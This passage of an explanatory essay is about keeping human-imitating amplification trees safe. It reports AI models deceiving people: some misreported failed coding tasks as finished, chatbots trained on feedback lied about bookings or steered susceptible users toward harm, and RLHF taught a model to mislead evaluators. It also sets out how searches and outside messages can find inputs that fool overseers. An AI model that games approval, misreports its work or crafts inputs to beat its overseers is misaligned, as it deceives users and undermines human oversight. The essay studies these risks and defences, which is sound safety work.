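Udell suggested that copies could decline questions about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, because it includes threats of this kind. Wei Dai asked what would happen when rivals or potential partners raised such questions, and whether people would then have to answer them without the tree's help. Udell admitted that this worried him. He thought researchers would probably need a good deal of decision theory to finish aligning AI. He hoped the tree could avoid the most dangerous parts, as human researchers have done while still making progress.

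Those researchers, though, could see where a line of thought was heading and stop. A copy who receives only the last question about extortion doesn't know the steps that led to it, and his parent may know only the previous step.

### Choosing the most convincing answer

A parent could ask many copies the same question and keep the answer he finds most convincing. This could save a great deal of work. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah imagines three agents who consider whether AI threatens humanity's survival. One thinks about abstract mathematics, another studies neural networks, and the third tries to predict how democracies will respond. Someone who could pick out the best argument would need to follow only that one.

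Christiano proposed that a tree should count as good if people would trust its beliefs over those of any rival program. Shah notes that the most convincing argument may be convincing for the wrong reasons, so a tree could meet this standard by convincing people with an invalid argument.

Suppose Hugh has 1,000 reports on the tunnel's safety. 990 are correct and 10 are wrong, but he finds each wrong report more convincing than any correct one, perhaps because the wrong ones leave out awkward details that make the correct ones sound unsure. He would be wrong 1% of the time if he picked a report at random, but always wrong if he picked the most convincing one. This can happen even if all ten wrong reports are honest mistakes.

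The harm depends on the selection pressure, which is measured in bits. Each bit means keeping half of the remaining candidates, which can at most double the share of wrong answers, so two bits can at most quadruple it.

| Hugh picks at random from | Selection pressure | Chance that he is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 reports | 0 bits | 1% |
| The 500 most convincing | 1 bit | 2% |
| The 100 most convincing | 3.3 bits | 10% |
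| The 20 most convincing | 5.6 bits | 50% |
| The single most convincing | 10 bits | 100% |

This example uses deliberately unfavourable numbers. If Hugh found all ten wrong reports less convincing than the best correct one, picking the most convincing report would always give him the right answer. Selection can therefore help a great deal when his judgment is sound at the top of the ranking.

But Hugh can judge well on average and still choose a wrong report. Suppose he ranks nine of the ten wrong reports at the bottom because they are absurd, but puts the tenth at the top. If he compared each wrong report with each correct one, he would prefer the correct one 90% of the time. He would still choose that tenth report from the full set every time.

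Selection can also build up across levels of the tree. If every parent in the tree asks ten copies the same question and passes up the most convincing answer, then after six levels the winning answer has been selected from a million candidates, which is about 20 bits of selection. If one candidate in a million has a flaw that makes it irresistible to Hugh, there is a 63% chance that the million include at least one such answer, and it will win every round. A group of different judges would be harder to fool this way, because an answer that exploits one person's blind spot might not convince another.

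Yudkowsky described a more extreme version in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined a tree whose members together carry out a clever search for whatever wins their approval. He expected the search to "hack" them, because people are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that the tree would have to become more capable without such a search. He thought their real disagreement was about whether hard thinking can be split up like this, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

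Ideas that cause copies to repeat them, or groups of copies that start to act like an agent, could create similar selection pressure even if no parent deliberately ranks answers.

### A low error rate in the wrong place

Selection can act on the questions as well as the answers. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses the gap between the natural distribution of questions, on which a person may be reliable, and the induced distribution that trained debaters send him.

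Training could produce this gap without any plan to deceive. Suppose Hugh handles most questions well but tends to ignore how rare something is, as people did in the breast cancer problem. A debater tries many ways of defending the tunnel and gets a reward whenever it wins. It wins more often when the argument ends with a question about the chance that a fire alarm is false, so training makes it end there more often, even if the debater knows nothing about Hugh's weakness.

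A tree can produce harmful questions with surprisingly little selection. If Hugh is wrong on 1% of natural questions, a process would need less than seven bits of selection pressure to send him only questions from that 1%. Twenty bits could turn an error rate of one in a million into near-certain failure. These are the worst cases, because rewarding a debater for winning might instead push it towards questions that Hugh answers well. But they show why a low error rate on ordinary questions can't guarantee safety.

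The project can test Hugh on the induced questions, but it would need to retest him after further training because the debaters may have changed their tactics. Ordinary questions are harder to define, because a transport planner and a doctor receive very different ones, and it isn't obvious which questions should count as natural for a tree that works on everything.

### Errors that survive review

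*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a related argument about AI agents that do safety research. Many tasks in this research have no clear test of success, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the errors that remain are ones they miss. Human researchers want approval too, but training optimizes the agents' work for it more strongly.

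The share of errors that reviewers miss can rise without more errors getting through. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80 and miss 20. Training then removes 76 of the 80 and changes nothing else. Reviewers now miss 83% of the remaining 24 errors, up from 20% of the original 100, but the number they miss is still 20. More errors will get through if training also rewards new errors that look convincing, or if reviewers see so few mistakes that they stop looking carefully.

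Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse results. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Some arguments may use ideas that people can't follow. Agents may also invent their own measures of success, and a flawed measure would affect all the later research that relied on it.

They also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose each of ten papers seems to double the odds that a new AI is safe. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may do little more than double the odds, as one paper would. A parent overcounts evidence in the same way when he treats ten reports on the tunnel as independent although every copy relied on the same survey.

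In most sciences, later work can correct such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Safety researchers may not get that chance, because they could find evidence that an AI is dangerous only after someone has deployed it.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't apply where people can check an answer reliably, as with a proof that a computer can verify. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current models' work are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These tests show that models present failures as successes, but the developers noticed these failures, so they are not examples of errors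 that reviewers miss.

The argument also applies less directly to a tree of imitators. A model trained to predict what Hugh would write gets no reward for pleasing him, so it should make plenty of errors that he would notice. The pressure to please returns if parents keep only the answers they like best, or if the project uses their ratings to train the model further.

### Search programs

Hugh might ask a computer to search for something instead of asking another copy. He supplies a test, the program tries an enormous number of candidates, and he reads whichever one passes. It may be something no human would have written. Udell's example is a search through all possible models of the world for one that fits some data. He thinks this is much more dangerous than human research, because computers can explore ideas that human brains can't.

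A result can pass the test and still contain something that Hugh didn't ask for. In Yudkowsky's example, someone wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program shows whether it does, but it is much harder to show that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A copy who asks for a model of tunnel traffic could likewise confirm that the model predicts last year's traffic without knowing what else it will do.

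The danger depends largely on what the test selects for. A search for the cheapest tunnel route returns a list of coordinates, and the test doesn't favour coordinates that would affect Hugh. A search for the explanation he rates most highly selects directly for its effect on him. A theorem prover is somewhere in between, because it searches for valid proofs rather than persuasive ones, but Udell fears it might return a proof that somebody will carry out a threat.

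Even a search aimed at Hugh would fail if it only tried strings at random. Suppose one string of text in 10³⁰⁰ would turn him against his task. Finding one would take about 1,000 bits of selection pressure, and picking the best of a billion random strings provides only 30. A program could do much better by changing a text slightly, keeping the changes that affect a model of Hugh, and repeating this thousands of times. This works only if nearly harmful texts already have some effect, which lets the program measure its progress. Researchers have begun to test such searches on people. A project could forbid Hugh from running open-ended searches, but he would lose a useful tool.

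### A harmless-looking message from outside

In Wei Dai's scenario, an outside rival, perhaps another AI, would do the dangerous searching itself and then send the tree an innocent-looking message. Avoiding such searches inside the tree would not protect against this attack.

For example, a contractor might send the city a bid that contains an unusual formula for sharing costs. Hugh sees nothing wrong with it and asks separate copies to work out what each part means. Their answers are harmless on their own, but when a parent puts them together, they form an argument that turns him against the project. Someone who checked the bid for manipulative text would find none, because the copies produced the argument themselves.

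One reader of Christiano's work described a way this could happen even if each copy sees only tiny messages. He believed that the copies could together carry out any calculation a computer can. An outsider's message could then act as a program that the copies run together, so protecting each copy from harmful messages might not secure the whole tree.

Such an attack would be difficult. The rival would have to predict how Hugh splits up questions and how he combines the answers, and a wrong guess at any step could ruin the message. The rival would need either a good model of Hugh or many chances to practise. A tree that answers questions from the public would provide far more of those chances than a private research tool.

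Udell replied that he had been imagining that no AI-assisted attacker had access to the tree. He wanted it to withstand only what it might run into during its own research. That is a reasonable aim for a tree cut off from the world, but a tree that reads bids, scientific papers or websites constantly takes in text written by strangers.

### Can there be a problem without an adversary?

In a comment on Udell's essay, Charlie Steiner argued that adversarial examples matter little unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. This is a good answer to the worry about the number of questions, because a very rare text is unlikely to come up by chance. It is a weaker answer to the problem of choosing the most convincing report, where Hugh gets the wrong answer every time even though nobody in the example is an adversary. The harm comes from a process that favours texts that exploit his weaknesses,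 and an honest parent can start one by looking for a good report. Steiner expected more trouble from self-reinforcing patterns of thought, which need no outside adversary.

Udell is also comforted that people have written few texts that overturn a reader's goals. If the copies think in ordinary human ways and avoid alien kinds of computer search, they should rarely write one either. This is fairly reassuring about hijacking, but much less so about honest error, because people have always written persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Physicists, for example, came to believe in the aether through ordinary human reasoning.

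A more optimistic reply, which Udell attributes to Christiano, is that safeguards may improve faster than the danger grows. Harmful questions are an accidental by-product of the tree's work, while people design safeguards on purpose, so extra computing power should strengthen the safeguards more than it increases the danger. Suppose a tree with ten times as many nodes produces ten times as many harmful questions. If each check catches 90% of the questions that earlier checks missed, one more check offsets the increase, and six more would be enough for a tree a million times larger.

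The calculation assumes that each check catches things the others miss. If copies of Hugh carry out all six, they may miss the same questions, and the extra checks will add work but little safety. It also assumes that the questions don't get harder to detect as the tree grows. But when parents choose the most convincing answers, a larger tree gives them more candidates, so the flaws in the winning answers may be better hidden. An outside attacker would weaken the argument further, because he would design his messages as deliberately as the project designs its safeguards.

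## Experiments in which algorithms search for inputs that mislead people

A program searching for a text that misleads Hugh would need to measure far more reactions than any person could give. Researchers therefore build a model to stand in for the person, use a program to search for inputs that fool the model, and then test those inputs on real people. They have done this with pictures, simple games and written answers. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether a search can find human weaknesses that seldom show up in ordinary life. The people in them made only small mistakes, so the results are better evidence about misleading people than about hijacking them.

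### A model in place of the person

In the picture experiments, the stand-in is a neural network that recognizes objects. Suppose a researcher wants people to see a cat in a photograph of a dog. If x is the photograph and δ is a change to its pixels, the program tries to make

P(cat | x + δ)

as large as possible, where P is the probability that the network gives to "cat" and the size of δ has to stay within a fixed budget. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect this probability. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and scales the whole change back if it has gone over budget. The program may repeat this hundreds of times, but people see only the finished picture. It will fool them only if they share the network's weakness.

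In the game experiments, the stand-in for a person is a model trained on records of how people played. Written answers are harder to search than images because a program can't change a word by 1%, as it can a pixel's brightness. Instead, a language model writes many answers, a second program predicts how much people would approve of each one, and training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score well.

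### Altered pictures

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used a program to alter photographs so that they would fool ten computer vision networks at once. They blurred the networks' inputs in roughly the way the eye does. They then showed the photographs to 38 people, each for about a fifteenth of a second, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. Participants made more mistakes when the program had altered the photograph towards the wrong answer.

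Any change might make a photograph harder to recognize, so the researchers also tried adding each pattern of changes upside down. This kept the amount of change the same but stopped it from lining up with the picture. People made fewer mistakes with the upside-down patterns. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the program had altered the picture towards "dog". They chose the program's target more often than chance, although this bias was clear only when they answered quickly. When people had as long as they wanted, the alterations generally didn't change what they saw.

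Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when the photograph showed something else. The program had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps on a scale of 255 for each colour value, participants chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A network not used in the search chose it 85% of the time.

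The effect was small but unlikely to be chance, and it grew with larger changes. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A copy of Hugh biased in this way would therefore have no doubts to report to his parent. The changes could influence a choice between two equally bad answers, but people made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what a photograph showed.

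*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects from changing the network that stands in for people. The study compared ordinary networks with "robustified" ones, which were trained on pictures altered to fool them. This training teaches a network to ignore many patterns that mean nothing to people, so a change that still fools it is more likely to affect people too. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

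People nearly always named the original animal when an ordinary network guided the search, but about 90% of their answers were something else when a robustified network guided it with the same budget. When the program aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guesses. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect. The largest of these changes, if spread evenly over the picture, would alter each colour value by about 8% of its full range.

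It isn't always clear that people who gave the answer the program was designed to produce were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues could say they had fooled their participants, because people with more time generally saw the original object. But if a program adds enough of a crab's outline to a photograph of a dog, "crab" may describe the result fairly well. Gaziv and colleagues found that varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, but this doesn't show what people would say after a careful look.

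Researchers have also disputed how much people and ordinary networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess how a machine will label a picture designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied a lot between people and pictures, and fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as which answers people could choose from. Gaziv and colleagues' results fit this criticism, since ordinary networks were poor guides to human weaknesses, but they also fit the worry that algorithms can find inputs that mislead people, since better networks were good guides.

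This is a problem for an amplification tree because its designers have to build a model that imitates Hugh as closely as possible. Anyone who obtained a copy could search it for weaknesses for as long as they liked, and the more closely it imitated Hugh, the more of his own weaknesses they would find.

### Rigged games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same approach to steer choices. In their first game, a player repeatedly picks one of two squares and sometimes wins a small reward. They trained a model on the choices of 484 people who had played without interference. They then trained a program against this model to time the rewards so that players would prefer a chosen square. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give one square more rewards than the other.

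When 157 new people played against the program, they picked the square it was steering them towards 70% of the time, even though the two squares had equal rewards available. The program mainly put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to pick it, so most of those rewards went unseen. The players reacted sensibly to the rewards they did see. A search tool could similarly mislead Hugh by showing him true facts in favour of the tunnel and producing the facts against it only when he was unlikely to read them.

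The second game tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the person playing. The 139 people who saw its order made 11.7 mistakes on average in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. Such a sequence would not look wrong, because each shape in it is ordinary.

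In the third game, a person could invest money with the program over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the program decided how much to give back. When trained to earn as much as possible, the program repaid generously at first to win the player's trust, then repaid less, and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version that repaid at random. The method can also steer people towards a fair outcome. When the researchers trained a program to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible, the gap between them narrowed.

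The program needs a model of the kind of player it will face. In the first game, a program trained against a simple learning algorithm reached only 58% against the model of human players, while the program designed for people reached 76%.

Later work has focused on understanding and detecting the attack. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues replaced the stand-in with a much simpler network whose inner workings they could examine, and proposed a way to audit a reward schedule for signs of covert steering. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applied versions of the two-square game and the investment game to language models. This setup is closer to a tree whose nodes are models, although the models tested were not imitating any particular person.

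### Answers that train for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This can become a search for misleading answers, even if nobody intends it, because people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right.

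Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages of text, with three minutes for each answer. For programming problems, they hired ten students with experience in the programming language, who had ten minutes and could run the code. The evaluators judged answers the model gave before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more when they judged correctly.

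In a pilot study, evaluators typically tried only two or three easy tests on each program, so the researchers used a simple rule in place of the programmers, rewarding the model whenever its code passed the two easiest tests. Agreement between this rule and real evaluators was almost as high as agreement among the evaluators.

The share of correct answers barely changed with training, but evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 48% of the faulty programs, up from 30%. For the questions about passages, the figure rose from 41% to 65% with one stand-in and from 47% to 70% with another. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more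 convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the evaluators' own tests.

A later critique casts doubt on what caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer had enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was never given the passages. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off. The model therefore often could not learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

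Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups, switched to a newer model, and repeated the training. Accuracy on the passages rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of correct answers. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two set-ups. They still think that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

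The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading more than it weakens the finding that such answers can mislead people. Human evaluators did accept more of the wrong answers, whatever caused the model to write them. An amplification tree could also have the same faulty set-up. If a copy of Hugh can't find out whether the ground under the river is stable, and his parent can't check, choosing the answer the parent likes best rewards only how the answer sounds.

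### Users who are easy to please

The model had no information about individual evaluators, so it could learn only what worked on people in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied models that do have information about the person whose approval they are trained to win. Other language models played the users, so the results show what a model can learn to do, but not how many real people would respond the same way.

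In one set of conversations, simulated users asked a chatbot for help with personal problems. A few rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the others preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual about the chatbot trained on this mix of users.

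The safeguards were only partly effective. Adding conventional safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of making the booking, which is harder to notice.

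Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has led real products to mislead people. A likely example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode supports the general prediction that such training can reward the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't confirm that a model can pick out the most susceptible 2% of real users.

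In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, and this selection moved real people's opinions by at most a few extra points. Choosing the best of 12 applies less than four bits of selection pressure, far less than a long search against a good model of one person could apply.

### Comparing the effects

The table leaves out Williams and colleagues, because they tested no people.

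| Experiment | People tested | Result with searched inputs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a photograph, smallest change (Veerabadran and colleagues) | About 390 | 52% chose the program's target | 50% by chance |
| Animal pictures (Gaziv and colleagues) | 119 | 60% chose the program's target | 11% by chance |
| Two squares (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 157 | 70% of choices went to the program's target | 50% for an even split |
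| Rare shapes (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 139 | 11.7 mistakes | 9.5 in random order |
| Passages (Wen and colleagues) | 35 | 65–70% of wrong answers accepted | 41–47% before training |
| Programs (Wen and colleagues) | 10 | 48% of wrong answers accepted | 30% before training |

Even the smallest effect could matter in a tree that relies on votes. If each copy of Hugh independently had a 52% chance of choosing the program's target, a majority of 1,001 copies would choose it about 90% of the time. This applies only when Hugh has no better reason for his choice, as in the experiment.

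The effects were common but not universal. For each pair of answers, Elsayed and colleagues compared each participant's accuracy on the altered photographs with their accuracy on the upside-down controls. Accuracy was lower on the altered photographs in 61 of 91 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about half. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training the model made 71% to 76% of the evaluators less accurate on the passages, depending on the stand-in, and nine of the ten programmers less accurate on the code. Veerabadran and colleagues also found photographs that biased separate groups of people in the same direction, so some of the effect must come from the picture rather than a few unusual viewers.

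As with the trick questions, these averages may not match Hugh's own failure rate. None of these papers reports how often one person would fail if he saw the same input repeatedly with no memory of having seen it before.

More time removed most of the effect on what people saw in Elsayed and colleagues' photographs, but Veerabadran and colleagues still found a bias when people could look for as long as they liked. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer time limits. Groups of people with no time limit supplied the correct answers to that study's questions about passages, so patient readers can evidently get them right, at least when nobody is arguing for the wrong answer.

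None of these studies compared people who had been warned with people who hadn't. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study knew that any answer might be wrong, because their job was to find wrong answers, but they still accepted many wrong ones. They didn't know that some answers came from a model trained to win approval. A specific warning about this might have made them more careful, or it might have made them reject good answers too.

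### The experiment that is missing

None of these researchers searched for a text that would reliably fool an expert who had been warned. Wen and colleagues came closest, but their evaluators were competent readers and student programmers with only a few minutes for each answer, and the model was trained to win approval in general rather than to exploit one person's weaknesses. A stronger test would use a good model of a particular engineer to search at length for a misleading text, warn the engineer, and then see whether the text fooled him on most attempts.

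Researchers could run a harmless version of this test by searching for a convincing but false cost estimate, asking the engineer to review it, and explaining the error afterwards. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a mistake would usually be easy to undo, so ethical concerns can't fully explain why this evidence is missing. Another reason is probably that a good model of one engineer would require a great deal of his time.

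A test for hijacking or severe distress would be much harder to justify than the experiments with pictures and games, which exposed people to very little risk. Gaziv and colleagues' protocol involved no more than minimal risk, and an ethics committee approved the games. Williams and colleagues gave ethics as one reason for not training on real users, even though they were studying bad advice and false bookings. In a hijacking test, the harm would be the result the researchers were looking for. A volunteer can normally withdraw if an experiment upsets him, but a text that changed his goals might also remove his wish to withdraw. If the test succeeded, the researchers would have a dangerous text that they couldn't safely publish for others to check.

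Experimenters could instead search against a model of the volunteer and never show him the result. This would protect him, but it wouldn't reveal how he would have reacted. Dezfouli and colleagues' program did better against its model than against people in the first game, and pictures that fooled ordinary networks hardly affected Gaziv and colleagues' participants.

In a tree made of models, an input that breaks the model breaks the node, whether or not it would have broken Hugh. The tree's designers could learn a lot about its safety by searching for such inputs, without showing a dangerous text to anyone. They still wouldn't know whether the model failed because it imitated Hugh poorly or because Hugh has the same weakness.

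## Breaking questions into pieces too small to do harm

A project could search for years and still miss some of the texts that would break Hugh. In 2016 Christiano suggested a defence that doesn't depend on finding them. The tree would cut each question into pieces so small that no copy of Hugh reads enough of it to be harmed. His goal was security amplification, making a group of copies harder to break than a single copy. His proposed method was meta-execution, in which the copies work out together how the tree should respond to a question that none of them reads in full.

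The gains in security have to multiply from one round of the method to the next. Ten rounds that each double an attacker's work multiply it by 1,024, while ten rounds that each add the original amount of work again multiply it by only 11. Hugh also has to be fairly secure at the start, because the method can't secure someone who fails on a large share of random questions. And it can remove only the weaknesses that come from Hugh, not those that a model acquires while learning to imitate him.

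### Following one sentence

The tree needs a way to refer to a text without showing it to anyone. Ought explains how to do this with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of text. Instead of asking "What is 300 × 5019?", Hugh can ask "What is #1 × #2?" The copy who receives this can open #1 and see 300, or pass #1 on unopened. A pointer can also lead to a message that contains more pointers, so one label can stand for a whole book.

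Suppose a contractor's bid includes the sentence "The old pumps cannot drain the tunnel", and the city wants to know whether it matters. The sentence could go through the tree like this:

1. Software stores the sentence behind the pointer #1. The Hugh at the root sees "What should we do about #1?" and asks a copy what #1 could mean, without opening it.
2. That copy sees only that #1 is a list of seven words, each behind its own pointer. He cuts the list after the third word and sends the two halves to two more copies.
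3. Those copies cut the halves again, until one copy opens a single pointer and reads "pumps". He replies that it is probably a noun for machines that move liquid, but that it could also mean shoes. Another copy reads "drain".
4. A copy who has seen neither word combines some of the answers. He reads "a noun with meaning #8, after an adjective with meaning #9" and replies that the phrase refers to things that fit both.
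5. By now the sentence has become "the claim that #10 cannot do #11 to #12". The Hugh at the root asks whether #10 is equipment that the city owns, and whether #11 is its job. Both answers are yes, so he recommends an inspection.

Nobody in the tree has read the whole sentence, though some copies need to see two words together. To rule out shoes as the meaning of "pumps," for example, one copy has to ask whether pumps of that kind could drain anything. Christiano described a similar procedure for a sentence Wei Dai had chosen. The copies try cutting it at every point, list the plausible meanings of each half, and judge how plausible each combination is.

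This is a lot of work for seven words, because each small decision that Hugh would normally make alone now takes its own tree. Christiano planned to do the work in stages, with an early round of the method cutting a long message into sentences and only a later round cutting sentences into words.

### What splitting does to each weakness

Suppose the phrase "not playing solitaire" breaks Hugh. If a message contains it, one copy of Hugh sees "playing" and another sees "solitaire", and neither is harmed. A copy could still write the phrase himself when describing what the message means. Hugh can't deliberately avoid a phrase he doesn't know about, but he can vary his wording at random. An attacker then has to create a situation where the copies are likely to write one unusual phrase even though they are varying their wording. Christiano expected this to be quite a bit harder than sending the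 phrase. In a large tree the phrase may still come up occasionally by chance, and he would leave those cases to reliability amplification.

Somebody eventually has to judge an unreasonably compelling argument, so keeping words apart doesn't help. In meta-execution, the copies would judge the argument in an abstract form, such as "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" For example, the argument might be that the city should build the tunnel because every other plan costs more. One copy notices that this requires a complete list of plans and a fair comparison of their costs, and other copies check the list and each cost. No copy that decides anything would see a stirring passage about the city's future. If one of the checks contains its own trick, another round can split it into smaller checks.

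It isn't clear that people can judge arguments this way, but Christiano pointed out that simple experiments could test it. A person could play the part of the copies and try to make good decisions about a subject without encountering some chosen idea. Christiano had tried meta-execution in a programming project, which left him more optimistic about it but unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming.

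A fixed point, meaning a bad argument that Hugh still approves of after any number of reviews, would defeat the approach. It would also survive every round of splitting, so the group could never be harder to break than that argument is to find. If finding it takes a million times as much work as finding an ordinary attack, and each round doubles the attacker's work, then security stops improving after about 20 rounds. Christiano thought it much more likely that people would be unable to judge arguments in pieces.

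A broken intuition is harder to split into smaller pieces, since Hugh can't explain a reaction that takes him a few seconds. The tree can still vary the details of the question, as Christiano suggested. If 20 copies of Hugh each get a different version of the thought experiment about simulations and torture and three of them panic, the tree can treat those three answers as a warning about the question instead of acting on them, but this doesn't help if all 20 panic.

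### Measuring how simple a question is

In 2018 Christiano sketched a more formal argument that splitting could make a tree secure. To define a simple question, he imagined someone picking a question at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. The person might type random letters, or ask about something that happened to him. Half the time he takes another random question, starts to answer it, and picks one of the sub-questions that come up. If μ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with question Q, then its complexity is

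k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A question he would pick one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and one he would pick one time in a billion has about 30. "How long is the tunnel?" is fairly simple by this measure. A page of argument that exploits one man's particular fears is very complex, because hardly anyone would write it by chance.

Questions below some complexity k₀ are too simple to split any further. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy of Hugh. Christiano hoped that kₐ is greater than k₀. If so, the tree can break any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on a group of copies would then have to be more complex than an attack on one copy, and a group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

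This works only if sub-questions really are simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose that question Q leads to N sub-questions and that one of them is Q′. Many other questions may lead to Q′ too. "When did #1 happen?" might come up when somebody asks whether #1 helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′, then

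μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

because the person picks a sub-question half the time and has a one in N chance of picking this one. Q′ is therefore simpler than Q whenever Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. With 16 sub-questions, this fraction is one in 32, or five bits. In other words, each sub-question has to discard about five bits of information about its parent, so that someone who saw only the sub-question would have less than a one in 32 chance of guessing where it came from.

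For example, suppose 64 questions lead to the same sub-question, and each has a probability of one in a billion. The sub-question then has a probability of at least two in a billion, so it is at least one bit simpler than each parent. If only eight questions lead to it, the formula gives a minimum probability of 0.25 in a billion, and the sub-question could be more complex than its parents.

If each sub-question were only one bit simpler than its parent, a tree would need 73 levels to get from a 100-bit question to 27-bit questions. To get there in six levels, each sub-question would have to be about 12 bits simpler, which by this formula means discarding about 17 bits. Real sub-questions may be simpler than the formula implies, because people could also come up with simple ones in other ways. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected researchers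 to find a better one.

### How small is small enough?

Christiano felt fairly safe about 10⁸ random questions, which correspond to about 27 bits, and quite unsafe about 10³⁰, which correspond to about 100 bits. These numbers also limit how many different questions Hugh could receive, because probabilities can't add up to more than one. For example, at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸.

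Saunders converted the two numbers into more familiar quantities:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English seem high because they are based on only about 2.6 bits per word. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. At one bit per letter and five letters per word, the range would be about 5 to 20 words. By either estimate, a copy could read a short sentence but not a report.

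Saunders called someone with this restriction a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each question and can read as much as he has time for. The copy of Hugh who reads survivors' accounts of a tunnel fire is a high-bandwidth overseer. A low-bandwidth Hugh could never open the accounts, and the same limit would apply to the answers other copies sent him about them.

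Christiano proposed a brute-force test of whether 10⁸ questions are safe. Ten people could write only about two million questions a year, but he guessed that people who look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who pick questions at random. If so, a year's work would be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He said he would be surprised if the search broke a careful overseer, and he thought a project could probably strengthen the overseer against any attack it found.

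Even a perfect score would leave room for many attacks. Suppose Hugh answers 10⁸ random questions without failing. The highest failure rate p that fits this result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)^(10⁸) = 0.05,

which is about 3 in 10⁸. A tree that asked 10¹² questions from the same distribution could therefore contain up to 30,000 attacks. If the test relied on a search instead of random questions, and the search helped only a tenth as much as Christiano guessed, the limit would rise to 300,000. It could be higher still if the tree's questions came from a different distribution.

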